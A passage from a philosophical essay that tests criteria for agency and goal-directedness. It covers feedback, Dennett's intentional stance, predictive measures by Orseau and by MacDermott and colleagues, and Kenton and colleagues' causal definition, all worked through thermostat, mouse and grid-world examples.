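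This gives a clear reason for excluding the rock even though it heads somewhere. It also has the strange consequence, which Babcock and McShea embrace, that outside guidance reduces agency. A beetle that cannot see the sky wanders aimlessly, yet it has more agency than one that can. A bacterium with no trail of food to follow is "fully agential" until it starves. By the same reasoning, a timer that runs regardless of the room's temperature should have more agency than a similarly complex thermostat that responds to it.

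That seems backwards. The thermostat can hold 20 °C because it responds to the room, and a system can be sensitive to a signal without being controlled by it. The current would carry the swimmer out to sea whatever she did, whereas the beetle uses the light to go where its own mechanisms are set to take it. Babcock and McShea are right that something internal has to separate an agent from a rock, but counting layers does not distinguish the swimmer's case from the beetle's.

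### Whose goal is it?

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the cybernetic account almost line by line. The 1943 paper defined behaviour as any change in a thing with respect to its surroundings. Taylor pointed out that a still object would then be "behaving" whenever things moved around it. This objection does little to weaken the account, because a still object supplies no energy and so fails the next condition anyway. Taylor also took the "definite correlation" that marks a goal to mean merely some mutual relation between things. On that reading, almost anything would have a goal, since everything is always in some relation to everything else.

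His more serious doubt was whether anyone can identify a machine's goal without implicitly relying on human purposes. We say the torpedo's goal is to hit the ship, not to stir up the water or use up its fuel, but perhaps only because we know what navies want.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. In an argument quoted in *The Things We Do*, they asked what essential difference it would make to an analysis of the behaviour of a car following a man if mechanical controls steered it instead of a human driver. If both cars swerve whenever the man swerves, calling only one of them purposeful seems arbitrary.

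The example counts against the view that a machine's behaviour must look different from a person's. It is less effective against Taylor, who later explained purpose by beliefs and desires, some of them tacit. He could say that the human driver's purpose lies in those beliefs and desires, and that the second car only behaves as if it had a purpose. That would bring back the dispute about the standard theory. The car is also an easy case because any onlooker can guess its goal, whereas a thermostat's goal is harder to identify than it seems.

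In ordinary weather, the thermostat keeps the room at 20 °C, keeps its own sensor at 20 °C and stops the pipes from freezing. All three descriptions fit its behaviour, but a disturbance can rule some of them out. If a lamp is next to the sensor on a cold night, the heater stays off while the room gets colder, so the thermostat is holding the temperature of its sensor steady. The householder will say that the thermostat has failed. Taylor would have a point here, because nothing has gone wrong in the thermostat's feedback loop, and "failed" refers to what the householder wanted.

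This is tolerable for a minimal criterion, which only has to establish that the system corrects towards some outcome. The lamp does, even if that outcome is not the one stated on the packaging. But disturbances will not always single out one goal. If two outcomes vary together under every disturbance anyone can arrange, feedback gives no reason to count one rather than the other as the goal.

Missing goals cause a different problem. The 1943 paper refers to "signals from the goal", but a torpedo in an empty sea receives none, and neither does a person searching the house for a key that is at the bottom of a river. Goals that are never reached are easier to deal with. When it is −15 °C outside, the thermostat's heater runs all the time and the room stays at 15 °C. An observer could open the thermostat and see that the dial is set to 20 °C, but this would abandon the rule of looking only at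 input and output. The observer could instead wait for milder weather. At 0 °C outside, a heater that never switched off would warm the room to 30 °C, but this one switches off at 20 °C. Similarly, the torpedo would turn if a ship came within range, and the search would end if the key were in a drawer.

This reply fails when the goal could not exist under any conditions. A program that searches for the largest prime number will run forever, because there isn't one, and no change in its surroundings would make it stop at the right place. If it has a goal, the goal is in its code. Beni and Friston make a related point that in a system with a model of what its actions will lead to, goals can be intended future states that may or may not come about. They think that people have such goals and the weather does not. Feedback can explain goals that a system could reach, but something inside the system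 has to specify the goals it could not.

### A machine that succeeds without feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues were not fully consistent about whether purpose requires feedback. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, but they also gave examples of purposeful behaviour without it. In one, a snake strikes at a frog so fast that nerve signals from its eyes probably could not reach its muscles in time to alter the strike. In another, an engineer aims a machine at a lamp, although the machine cannot detect light.

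The snake's strike shows that a single movement can have a goal without feedback during the movement. This is awkward for Frankfurt's account of guidance, at least if guiding a movement means correcting it. But the snake watches the frog before it strikes and may strike again if it misses, so feedback could still be necessary for the snake as a whole to be goal-directed.

A fully pre-programmed machine is a better test of whether persistence requires feedback. Flint's *Feedback is central to agency* describes a car with every turn of a known route written into its program. The car arrives if the route is exactly as expected, but it would have made the same turns if a lorry had been parked across the road. Its success is no more evidence of a goal than that of the rock that happened to be the right size to block a pipe. Babcock and McShea make the same point about an imaginary beetle with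 every footfall programmed in advance, because a single bump could send it permanently the wrong way. These machines succeed without being persistent, so they do not show that persistence is possible without feedback.

A small change to the timer does show it. The modified timer has a thermometer on the outside wall and runs the heater for a share of the time equal to (20 − outside temperature) ÷ 30. At 5 °C outside the share is a half, and at −5 °C it is five-sixths. The room settles at about 20 °C in any steady weather between −10 and 20 °C, the same range the thermostat can manage. Yet the device never measures the room's temperature, so it gets no feedback on the effects of its heating. Engineers call this feed-forward control.

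The device cannot correct for a disturbance that its designer did not plan for. If somebody leaves a window ajar and the leak rises from 0.02 to 0.03, then at 5 °C outside the room cools to 15 °C, and the device does not change its heating. The thermostat holds 20 °C by running its heater three-quarters of the time, although it has no window sensor. The designer could add sensors to the device for the window and other disturbances, but would have to anticipate them all. Feedback is therefore not strictly necessary for goal-directedness over a fixed range of disturbances, but it is very hard to do without when nobody knows the range in advance, as is usually the case for animals and most useful machines.

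### What the loop lets in

Feedback is not sufficient for agency either, unless we accept very simple devices as agents. A toilet cistern refills after every flush or leak until a float shuts the valve. *The Things We Do* compares it to the water clock of Ktesibios, an ancient Greek engineer who needed to keep the water in a vessel at a constant level. If a negative feedback loop were enough for agency, the cistern would be an agent, and people would have been building artificial agents for over two thousand years.

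Of the standard cases, the rock, the calculator and the image classifier have no such loop, because nothing they put out comes back to correct what they do next. The thermostat and the bacterium each have one. The bacterium swims in straight runs broken by random tumbles, and it makes the runs longer where there is more food, so on average it moves towards the food. A chess program has a loop over the course of a game. If somebody moves one of its pieces out of turn, it searches again from the new position and still plays to win.

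AlphaGo's policy network is harder to classify. When somebody plays its moves on a real board, the results return to it as the next position, and it usually responds to a setback with a good move. But no part of it measures how far it is from winning. If "control by error" describes only what a system does, the network qualifies during a game, and so does the frozen policy of a reinforcement learner. If it requires a part that compares the present state with the goal, like the thermostat's, neither clearly qualifies. During training, the learner has a second loop, in which reward changes the policy.

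A language model's output returns to it as input, as the signal does in an amplifier with feedback, but this alone does not correct the output towards a goal. A software agent that runs tests after each code fix and tries again when one fails does have a correcting loop.

So feedback is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. It is good evidence of goal-directedness, because a system that keeps returning to one outcome despite disturbances nobody planned for is unlikely to be doing so by luck. But the cistern gives the same evidence, and we can explain and predict its behavior from the float and valve without mentioning its goal.

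## Goals ascribed because they predict behaviour

Perhaps an agent is simply a system whose behaviour is easier to predict by assuming it has a goal than by working through its mechanism. Hardly anyone could work out a chess computer's next move from its circuits, so it is much easier for an opponent to assume that the computer wants to win and then look for its best move. But a plumber who knows about a cistern's float and valve gains nothing by supposing that the cistern wants to be full.

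### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) used a chess computer to distinguish three strategies of prediction, which he called stances. An observer taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature, as when a gardener expects a branch to break under snow. This method would work for the chess computer in principle, but the observer would have to trace the electricity through every circuit.

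An observer who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. Anyone can look at an alarm clock and predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, although the prediction fails if the clock breaks. Predicting the chess computer's moves from this stance means following its program step by step. Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to do that.

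An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett gives the example of a chess computer that will not take your knight because it would lose a rook a few moves later. The stance rarely predicts the exact move, but it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

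By 1981 Dennett held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. A minimal criterion for agency can rely on his more cautious claim from 1971, that the prediction is the same whether we call the ascribed states "beliefs" or something more modest. We can then say that a chess computer has the goal of winning without settling whether it has rich mental states.

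### The stone and the thermostat

The intentional stance does not help predict how a thrown stone moves, an example that *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes from Dennett. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path. Newton's laws predict the whole path without ascribing a desire to the stone.

The thermostat is a borderline case. One can describe it by a rule, "if the room is colder than the set point, turn on the heater", or by a goal, "keep the room close to the set point". The two descriptions are about equally simple and lead to the same predictions. Dennett was willing to grant the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, but thought even this too generous, because it has no concept of a room or of cold. The same mechanism, connected differently, could control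 the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear so people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to move the control system to another job without rebuilding it, and so gives us more reason to say that its internal states are about heat and the room it heats. For Dennett, the simple thermostat and the improved one differ in degree.

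Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would exclude the simple thermostat. He proposed a "unity condition", under which we may explain behaviour by goals only if doing so groups together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so we can describe everything the creature does without mentioning food. Another animal stalks, digs, climbs or waits, depending on what it sees and smells. These episodes share only that each is likely to get the animal food, so we need the goal to describe the pattern.

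The condition makes Dennett's idea more exact by specifying what a goal has to contribute. The thermostat fails it because a single rule covers all its behaviour. A chess program passes because it defends its king in very different positions, with very different moves. The bacterium is closer to the sea creature than to the hunter, at least if "swim straight for longer when food is increasing" covers most of what it does. Bennett accepted that unity is a matter of degree, but added that some things have too little of it to qualify.

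### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison between stances into a calculation. They consider a system that receives an input and returns an output at each step. They call it a device when it is described directly by its input-output rule, and an agent when it is described by a utility function and the assumption that it usually chooses the output that best serves that function. Any system can be described in both ways, so they test which kind of description makes the observed behaviour more probable.

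The observer does not know in advance which rule or which goal to try, and therefore tries them all. Let D be the probability that the devices give to the observed outputs, averaged over every rule under consideration, with each rule weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. Let G be the same average over every goal. Orseau and colleagues start from even odds between the two kinds, so Bayes' rule gives

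P(agent | behaviour) = ½G ÷ (½D + ½G) = G ÷ (D + G).

If the behaviour has a probability of 0.03 under the goals and 0.01 under the rules, the system has a 75% probability of being an agent. If the goals and the rules predict a thermostat's outputs equally well, the probability is 50%, no matter how long anyone watches it.

The test was tried on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device in this world responds only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it. This gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules. An agent's goal is to reach a particular one of the four balloons. At each step it makes a best move towards that balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The observer does not know ε and averages over its possible values. Devices can also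 depart from their rules at random.

The results are negative log likelihoods, −ln D and −ln G. A lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 2.3 means one description is ten times as probable as the other.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
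| Set off for one balloon, then went to another | 64.49 | 30.30 if agents can change goals, 92.14 if not |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The odds are more than 200 million to one that the circling triangle is a device, and about 940 to one that the triangle that went straight to a balloon is an agent. The odds are nearly 100,000 to one that the triangle that took a roundabout route is also an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach that something reacting only to the next square would be unlikely to get there even inefficiently.

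The result for changing goals is less reassuring. If each agent must keep one goal throughout, the triangle's path is a very inefficient way to reach any balloon, and the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. Orseau and colleagues then let agents change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, and the odds for the same path became hundreds of trillions to one that it is an agent. The second verdict is better supported, since agents that can change goals predict the path by far the best, with a score of 30.30. But an observer who had not considered such agents would have been confidently wrong.

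The test also handles random movement poorly. It gives a 92% probability that the randomly moving triangle is a device, although the triangle follows no rule. Assigning every move a probability of one in four would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than the score of either description. The test allows only two explanations, device or agent, so it divides the whole probability between them even when both are poor.

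The choice of weights matters too. In an idealised version of the test, the devices include every rule that a computer could follow, and a rule that takes ℓ bits to write down has a weight of 2^−ℓ. But one such rule is "work out what would best serve this goal, and do it", so describing an agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra bits, however long anyone watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising rules that take a long time to compute. The agents' planning would escape this penalty, however, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they propose, for example, doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. That may be sensible, but the idea of an agent gives no reason to double it rather than triple it, and borderline cases could depend on the choice.

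### Measuring how much a goal helps

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how much ascribing a goal to a system improves predictions of its behaviour, rather than whether the system is an agent. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions by supposing that it optimises that function.

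To calculate the score, one first has to decide what such a supposition predicts, since an agent might be good or bad at reaching its goal. For every level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as it can be. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) These policies assume nothing about the system except its goal and its competence. The score is how well the best of them predicts the system's actual decisions, compared with guessing at random:

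score = the highest average of [ln p(decision) − ln(1/n)],

where p is the probability that the policy gives to the decision the system actually made, and n is the number of options. If the system makes several decisions, their contributions add up.

In their example, a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The best predictor is a policy that also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

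The formula from MacDermott and colleagues can also be applied to a thermostat, though they do not discuss one. Suppose that the room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, that the goal is to move its temperature towards the set point, and that the thermostat makes the wrong choice 5% of the time. The average log probability is 0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05 = −0.20, and the score is about 0.49. The thermostat is thus more goal-directed than the mouse, because its behaviour is more consistent. The score measures only how strongly behaviour indicates a goal, so a higher score does not imply a richer inner life.

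Doubling all the utilities, or adding ten to each, does not change the score. A system that chooses at random scores zero, and so does any system whose decisions cannot affect the utility. Oddly, avoiding a goal counts as much as pursuing it, so a thermostat wired backwards, which makes the wrong choice 95% of the time, also scores 0.49. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such systems a negative score. Scores for different problems are also hard to compare, because a single choice among ten options can score up to 2.3.

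A small experiment scored policies in a grid where wind sometimes blows the traveller towards a cliff. The more often a policy moved at random, the lower it scored. Enlarging the goal from one square to four made the task easier and reduced the optimal policy's score from 37.8 to 18.9. Many more policies do well when the target is large, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it. However, the score stayed between 32 and 36 when it was based on whichever utility function best predicted the policy. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted it better than the goal it was optimal for.

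Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a related measure that does not start from a particular goal. They compare picking a policy at random with picking a reward function at random and then finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely to produce it. In a stricter version, only a few states have rewards, so a good policy has to look several steps ahead. They tested the idea in random environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful feature for their classifier was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies with high ratings tended to keep moving and to keep more states within reach. A system whose goal was to stay put would probably get a low rating, however well it did so.

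### A goal for every behaviour

All of these proposals have to deal with the fact that every behaviour fits some goal. The simplest such goal is a constant reward function, which assigns the same number to every outcome. Every action is optimal under this function, so a rock, a calculator and a cloud all maximise it. Defining an agent as anything that behaves optimally for some utility function would therefore make everything an agent.

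Dennett raised a version of this problem about the lectern he was speaking from. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay where it is, and the lectern does. Dennett answered that ascribing these states gives us no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

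The formal versions make this answer precise. An agent with a constant reward has no reason to prefer any move, so we can only give each of the triangle's four moves a probability of one in four. For the 25 steps in circles, that gives a score of 25 × ln 4 = 34.7, far worse than the devices' 18.0. In MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a constant reward always scores zero, because every policy is equally successful and the most random of them is a pure guess.

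One can also cheat in the opposite direction, with a utility function that rewards only what the system did, such as one that gives 1 for the exact 25 moves the triangle made and 0 for anything else. This predicts the path perfectly, but writing the goal down means listing all 25 moves at two bits each, or 50 bits in total. If we weight goals by their length, this one starts with a weight of 2^−50, and −ln(2^−50) is again 34.7. So a goal copied from the behaviour does no better than a goal that fits everything.

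MacDermott and colleagues block this trick by choosing which variables a goal may refer to. If it may refer to the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score. They therefore recommend measuring goals over other things, such as where the mouse ends up. (For the same reason, they think it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces.)

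These replies deal with the problem of the constant reward function. The problem is serious if an agent is defined as anything that optimises something, but not if an agent is defined as anything we can predict better by assuming that it optimises something.

### Optimal by accident

The rock that happens to block a pipe is a harder case, because its supposed goal, "keep the water in", is neither empty nor copied from its behaviour. The goal is short, and it correctly predicts that the rock will stay where it is. Kenton and colleagues use the rock as an objection to Orseau and colleagues' test, which considers only what a system actually does. They also object that the test cannot work where very little behaviour is possible. If a system makes one choice between left and right, the choice takes one bit to describe, and no goal or rule could be shorter.

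Under MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the rock's score depends on how we model it. If we give the rock only one option, it scores zero, since ln 1 = 0. But an observer might list two options, being in the pipe and being out of it. The rock is always in the pipe, so it then scores ln 2, or about 0.69, as much as the perfect mouse. The second model seems perverse, because a rock does not choose where to be, but we can rule it out only if we already know which things make decisions.

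A moving object can also pass by accident. Suppose a ball rolling across Orseau and colleagues' grid covers another ten squares in a straight line. The red balloon happens to lie further along that line, and the other three balloons are behind the ball. In their formulas, the goal of reaching the red balloon has a weight of 1/4, and averaging over ε multiplies the probability of ten correct moves by 1/11, so G is 1/44. The devices have to learn from the path itself that the ball keeps going straight. They give the first move a probability of 1/4, the next 2/5, then 3/6 and so on, so D is 1/286. The formulas therefore give the ball an 87% probability of being an agent.

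Watching for longer can show that a goal was wrongly ascribed. If the ball rolls past the balloon, predictions based on the goal soon fail, while those based on the rule hold. Dennett asks for reliable predictions in large numbers, so ten correct ones are not enough. But longer observation may never rule out a goal for the rock, which could sit in the pipe for a thousand years and confirm the prediction every day. Kenton and colleagues exclude the rock because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

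MacDermott and colleagues recognise that their score describes a system only in the situations it actually meets, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that observing a system after deliberately changing its surroundings might separate its real goals from ones that merely happen to fit its behaviour. A predictive account can adopt this suggestion, but it must then count predictions about what the system would do under other conditions as well as what it actually does.

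### Missing cheese and other kinds of cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse. In the first, there is no cheese, so no move is better than any other, and a mouse searching hard for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. In the second, a stone, which cannot move, replaces the mouse, so its best possible behaviour is the same as its random behaviour. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

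MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives zero in all three cases, provided that the utility depends only on reaching the cheese or the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard think the answer for the black hole depends on how the model is set up, but if every move leads to the same utility, the most random policy is a pure guess and the score must be zero. They also object that zero is the highest score available without cheese, so every mouse counts as equally goal-directed there. This seems harmless if the score measures evidence, because a room without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese. Testing that would require a room with cheese in it.

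Their point about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. They ask how we can distinguish being directed at a goal from being directed at the same goal with one more condition attached. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or only to stop being hungry. It might or might not accept cream cheese, or cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. The windy grid contained a real example, since the goal that best predicted the policy was narrower than the goal for which the policy was optimal.

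Experiments can answer some of these questions. We can offer the mouse cream cheese, or feed it first. Bennett had a similar rule for a monkey that gives an alarm call. To show that the monkey wants the others to believe a leopard is nearby, and not merely that it wants them to climb a tree, we need cases where the call would lead them to do something other than climb that also makes sense if there is a leopard. But we can always add another condition, and no finite series of experiments can rule them all out.

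A minimal criterion for agency does not need to identify a system's exact goal. If "cheese", "this cheese" and "food" all predict a mouse's behaviour much better than any simple rule does, we have good reason to call the mouse an agent without knowing which of them is its goal. Dennett goes further and holds that where two interpretations predict equally well, there may be no fact about which is correct. The objection that several goals can fit the same behaviour is more pressing for anyone who wants to know exactly what a particular machine is aiming at, which is often what matters for safety.

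Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that the method can be extended to more than one agent. If two mice race for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. Models of such situations exist, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This practical limit on measuring goals gives no reason to think that competing mice have none. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something does not show that it is absent.

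Looking inside a system, instead of at its behaviour, may not reveal its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a second program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak support for such a general claim. The result may be due to the kind of program they used, as they concede, and sorting points into two groups is a goal only in a very thin sense. But they are right that different arrangements can serve the same goal, since two chess programs may both play to win and have nothing obvious in common inside.

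### Whether the patterns are real

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness measures capture only how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Orseau and colleagues also call their definition relative, because the result depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. If so, it might seem that a thermostat could be an agent for a householder but not for an engineer, and that we would all stop being agents if a clever enough person observed us.

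In *True Believers*, Dennett used an example from Robert Nozick. Martians with perfect knowledge of physics can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors, without ever thinking of him as wanting anything. But the broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Dennett argued that if the Martians did not see what these movements have in common, they would miss a real regularity. In his view, we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact.

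In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that a pattern exists in some data if the data has a description shorter than a full listing, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. He illustrated this with frames of 900 dots showing black and white bars, with varying amounts of random noise. Any frame can be transmitted by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the bars are clear, it is shorter to describe them and then list the exceptions.

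Dennett's criterion can be applied to the grid-world results because a negative log likelihood divided by ln 2 is a description length in bits. Listing the 25 moves of the triangle that ran in circles takes 50 bits. Describing them as a device's moves takes 26 bits and as an agent's moves 54. Only the device description is shorter than the list, so the path contains a device's pattern but not an agent's. Listing the 100 random moves takes 200 bits, and both the device and agent descriptions are longer. By Dennett's criterion, the random triangle is neither a device nor an agent, which is a better answer than a 92% probability of being a device.

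Listing the 66 moves of the roundabout route takes 132 bits. Describing them as a device's moves takes 121 bits, and describing them as an agent's takes 104. Both descriptions are shorter than the list, so both patterns are present in the moves. Dennett expected such cases and imagined two people betting on the next dot in a series. One uses a simple pattern with many exceptions, and the other uses a complicated pattern with few. Both get rich, and neither has to be wrong. In the same way, a householder and an engineer can both be right about a thermostat.

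The disagreement with Rajcic and Søgaard is therefore narrower than it first appears. Both sides accept that a goal is part of a description and that several descriptions may work. Dennett adds that the observer does not decide how much each description shortens the account. That seems correct once someone has fixed what to record and in what terms. The 900 dots are already listed, but someone still has to decide what counts as the triangle's moves or the rock's options.

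The predictive test gives a clear answer for some of the standard cases but not for others. A falling rock is not an agent, because ascribing a goal to it adds nothing to the physics. Ascribing a goal to a calculator doesn't help either. To predict what a calculator that wants the right answer will display, we have to do the sum, which is all its rule requires. The chess program is an agent, and so is AlphaGo's policy network, which Orseau and colleagues discuss. The network only reacts to the position on the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than a mechanical one, which would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

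The image classifier is a difficult case because "it wants to label the picture correctly" is also much shorter than a list of its numbers, so the reasoning that makes the policy network an agent makes the classifier one too. MacDermott and colleagues' measure can distinguish the two because a move changes the board while a label does not change the photograph, but this stops working if the observer also records what people do with the label. A goal also predicts the reinforcement learner and its frozen policy equally well as long as they play identical games, although only the learner would adapt if the rules changed.

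## Whether the system would act differently if its actions had other effects

Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A plumber who was blocking a pipe with a rock on purpose would fetch a bigger rock if the pipe were wider, but a rock that just happened to block the pipe would not adjust. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would probably charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

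The definition keeps Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons, but tests for this by experiment rather than by how well a goal predicts behaviour. An experimenter changes what the system's actions lead to, makes sure the system can find out, and watches whether its policy changes. Unlike Orseau and colleagues' test, this works even for a system that makes only one choice.

### Variables and their mechanisms

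Kenton and colleagues state the definition in terms of causal graphs, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B even if everything else in the diagram stayed the same. To find the arrows, an experimenter intervenes by setting A from outside and checking whether B changes. Watching without intervening can mislead, since a barometer falls before a storm but pushing its needle down doesn't cause one.

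The graph for the mouse on ice has three variables: the direction in which the mouse sets off, the square where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. The direction affects the square, which affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each variable a mechanism, a further variable that specifies how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism for the final square is the slipperiness of the ice, here a 0.75 probability that the mouse ends up where it headed. The mechanism for getting the cheese is the 0.9 probability that the cheese is on the right. The mechanism for the direction is the mouse's policy.

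Experimenters can intervene on an ordinary variable, for example by picking the mouse up once and putting it on the left-hand square, which gives it no chance to prepare. They can also intervene on a mechanism, for example by spreading grit on the ice every day for a month, which the mouse can learn from. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) draws the same distinction for games with several players, who can adapt to interventions that come before they choose their policies but not to those that come after.

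In most physical systems, mechanisms do not respond to each other. For example, countries differ in altitude, but the law that relates altitude to air temperature is the same in all of them. Agents are an exception because their policies respond to the mechanisms of things that their actions affect. The mouse's direction affects whether it gets the cheese, and the usual place of the cheese affects the mouse's policy. Although this resembles the backward causation that gave teleology a bad reputation, the cause still comes before the effect, because the mouse learns where the cheese usually is before it sets off.

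### Moving the cheese

With the cheese usually on the right, going right was the better choice, by 0.70 to 0.30. Suppose the experimenters now put the cheese on the right only one time in ten. Going right then succeeds with probability

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30,

and going left with probability 0.70. The figures have swapped, so a mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change will go left.

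Changing the ice can have the same effect. If the mouse ends up where it headed only a quarter of the time, the best way to reach the right-hand square is to head left. If the experimenters change both the ice and the cheese, heading right is best again.

A smaller change may not reveal whether the mouse is an agent. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops from 0.9 to 0.6, going right still succeeds with probability 0.55, against 0.45 for going left. A perfectly rational mouse would still go right, so an experimenter who tried only such small changes could not distinguish it from a clockwork mouse that always goes right. An unchanged policy therefore counts against agency only if a different policy would now be better.

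### From experiments to a diagram

A system's behaviour can change for reasons other than its consequences. The rock in the pipe, for example, may shrink when the water pressure rises, because fast water wears rock away. Kenton and colleagues can exclude such cases by cutting the link between the system's actions and their effects. If somebody carries the mouse to a random square whichever way it sets off, the mouse has no reason to adapt to where the cheese is, and its policy should stop responding to the cheese's location. The rock still wears away even if a pump keeps the flow the same whatever the rock's size.

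Their algorithm for discovering agents has three steps:

1. Take every pair of variables, mechanisms included. Hold all the others fixed, vary one of the pair, and draw an arrow if the other changes.
2. Check each arrow between mechanisms, such as the one from the cheese's usual place to the mouse's policy. Mark it if the policy still responds when getting the cheese has no further effects, but stops responding when the mouse's direction has no effects.
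3. If a marked arrow points to a variable's mechanism, label that variable a decision. If a marked arrow starts from its mechanism, label it a goal. Decisions and goals that marked arrows connect belong to the same agent.

Step 2 also separates goals from means. The mouse's policy responds to how slippery the ice is, but it wouldn't if the mouse got the cheese wherever it ended up. The mouse's final square is therefore only a means, and the cheese is the goal. If no mechanism responds to any other, the algorithm finds no agents.

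Kenton and colleagues proved that the algorithm recovers the right diagram under five assumptions, some of them demanding. Agents must respond to every change with the best policy available, for example, and experimenters must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like. Another assumption rules out separate agents with the same goal. If a person and a robot assistant share a goal, the algorithm reports them as a single agent.

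Hardly anyone could run all these experiments on a real system. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper with Kenton and colleagues, accepted this in an online discussion of it. He said the experiment is valuable mainly because someone could run it in principle, which makes it clearer what we are claiming when we call something an agent. This is a good reason to use the experiment to define agency, but not a reason to use it to detect agents in practice.

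The test can settle disputes even as a thought experiment. One proposal to stop recommendation systems from nudging people towards extreme views was to reward the system for the clicks a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if people reacted differently to what they are shown. If the user model learned from past clicks, its predictions would change, and so would the policy the system learned. The system would thus be adapting to how its recommendations change people, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

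*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that approaches like this one model agents from the outside and do not explain the mechanism that initiates an act. That is true, but a minimal criterion does not seem to need such an explanation. The experiment establishes that the mouse's policy depends causally on what its actions lead to, and how the mouse's brain produces this dependence is a separate question.

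### A heater that cools

Kenton and colleagues test the thermostat by imagining that its heater cools the room. In the toy room from earlier, suppose it is 5 °C outside and 19.4 °C inside, and the heater now removes 0.6 °C a minute instead of adding it. The room is below 20 °C, so the thermostat switches the heater on. The temperature falls to 18.5 °C after one minute and 17.6 °C after two. The room is still too cold, so the heater stays on, and the temperature keeps falling towards −25 °C.

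A thermostat can correct for an open window but not for a change in the effect of its own switching. If that effect were reversed, its negative feedback would become positive feedback, and every correction would increase the error. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

They reach a different verdict if the system includes the people who designed it. Had the designers known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have given the thermostat the opposite rule, so that it switched the heater on when the room was too warm. In this weather it would leave the heater off, and the room would cool only to 5 °C. That is still far from 20 °C, but the test requires the policy to change to suit the new situation, not to succeed. So the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent.

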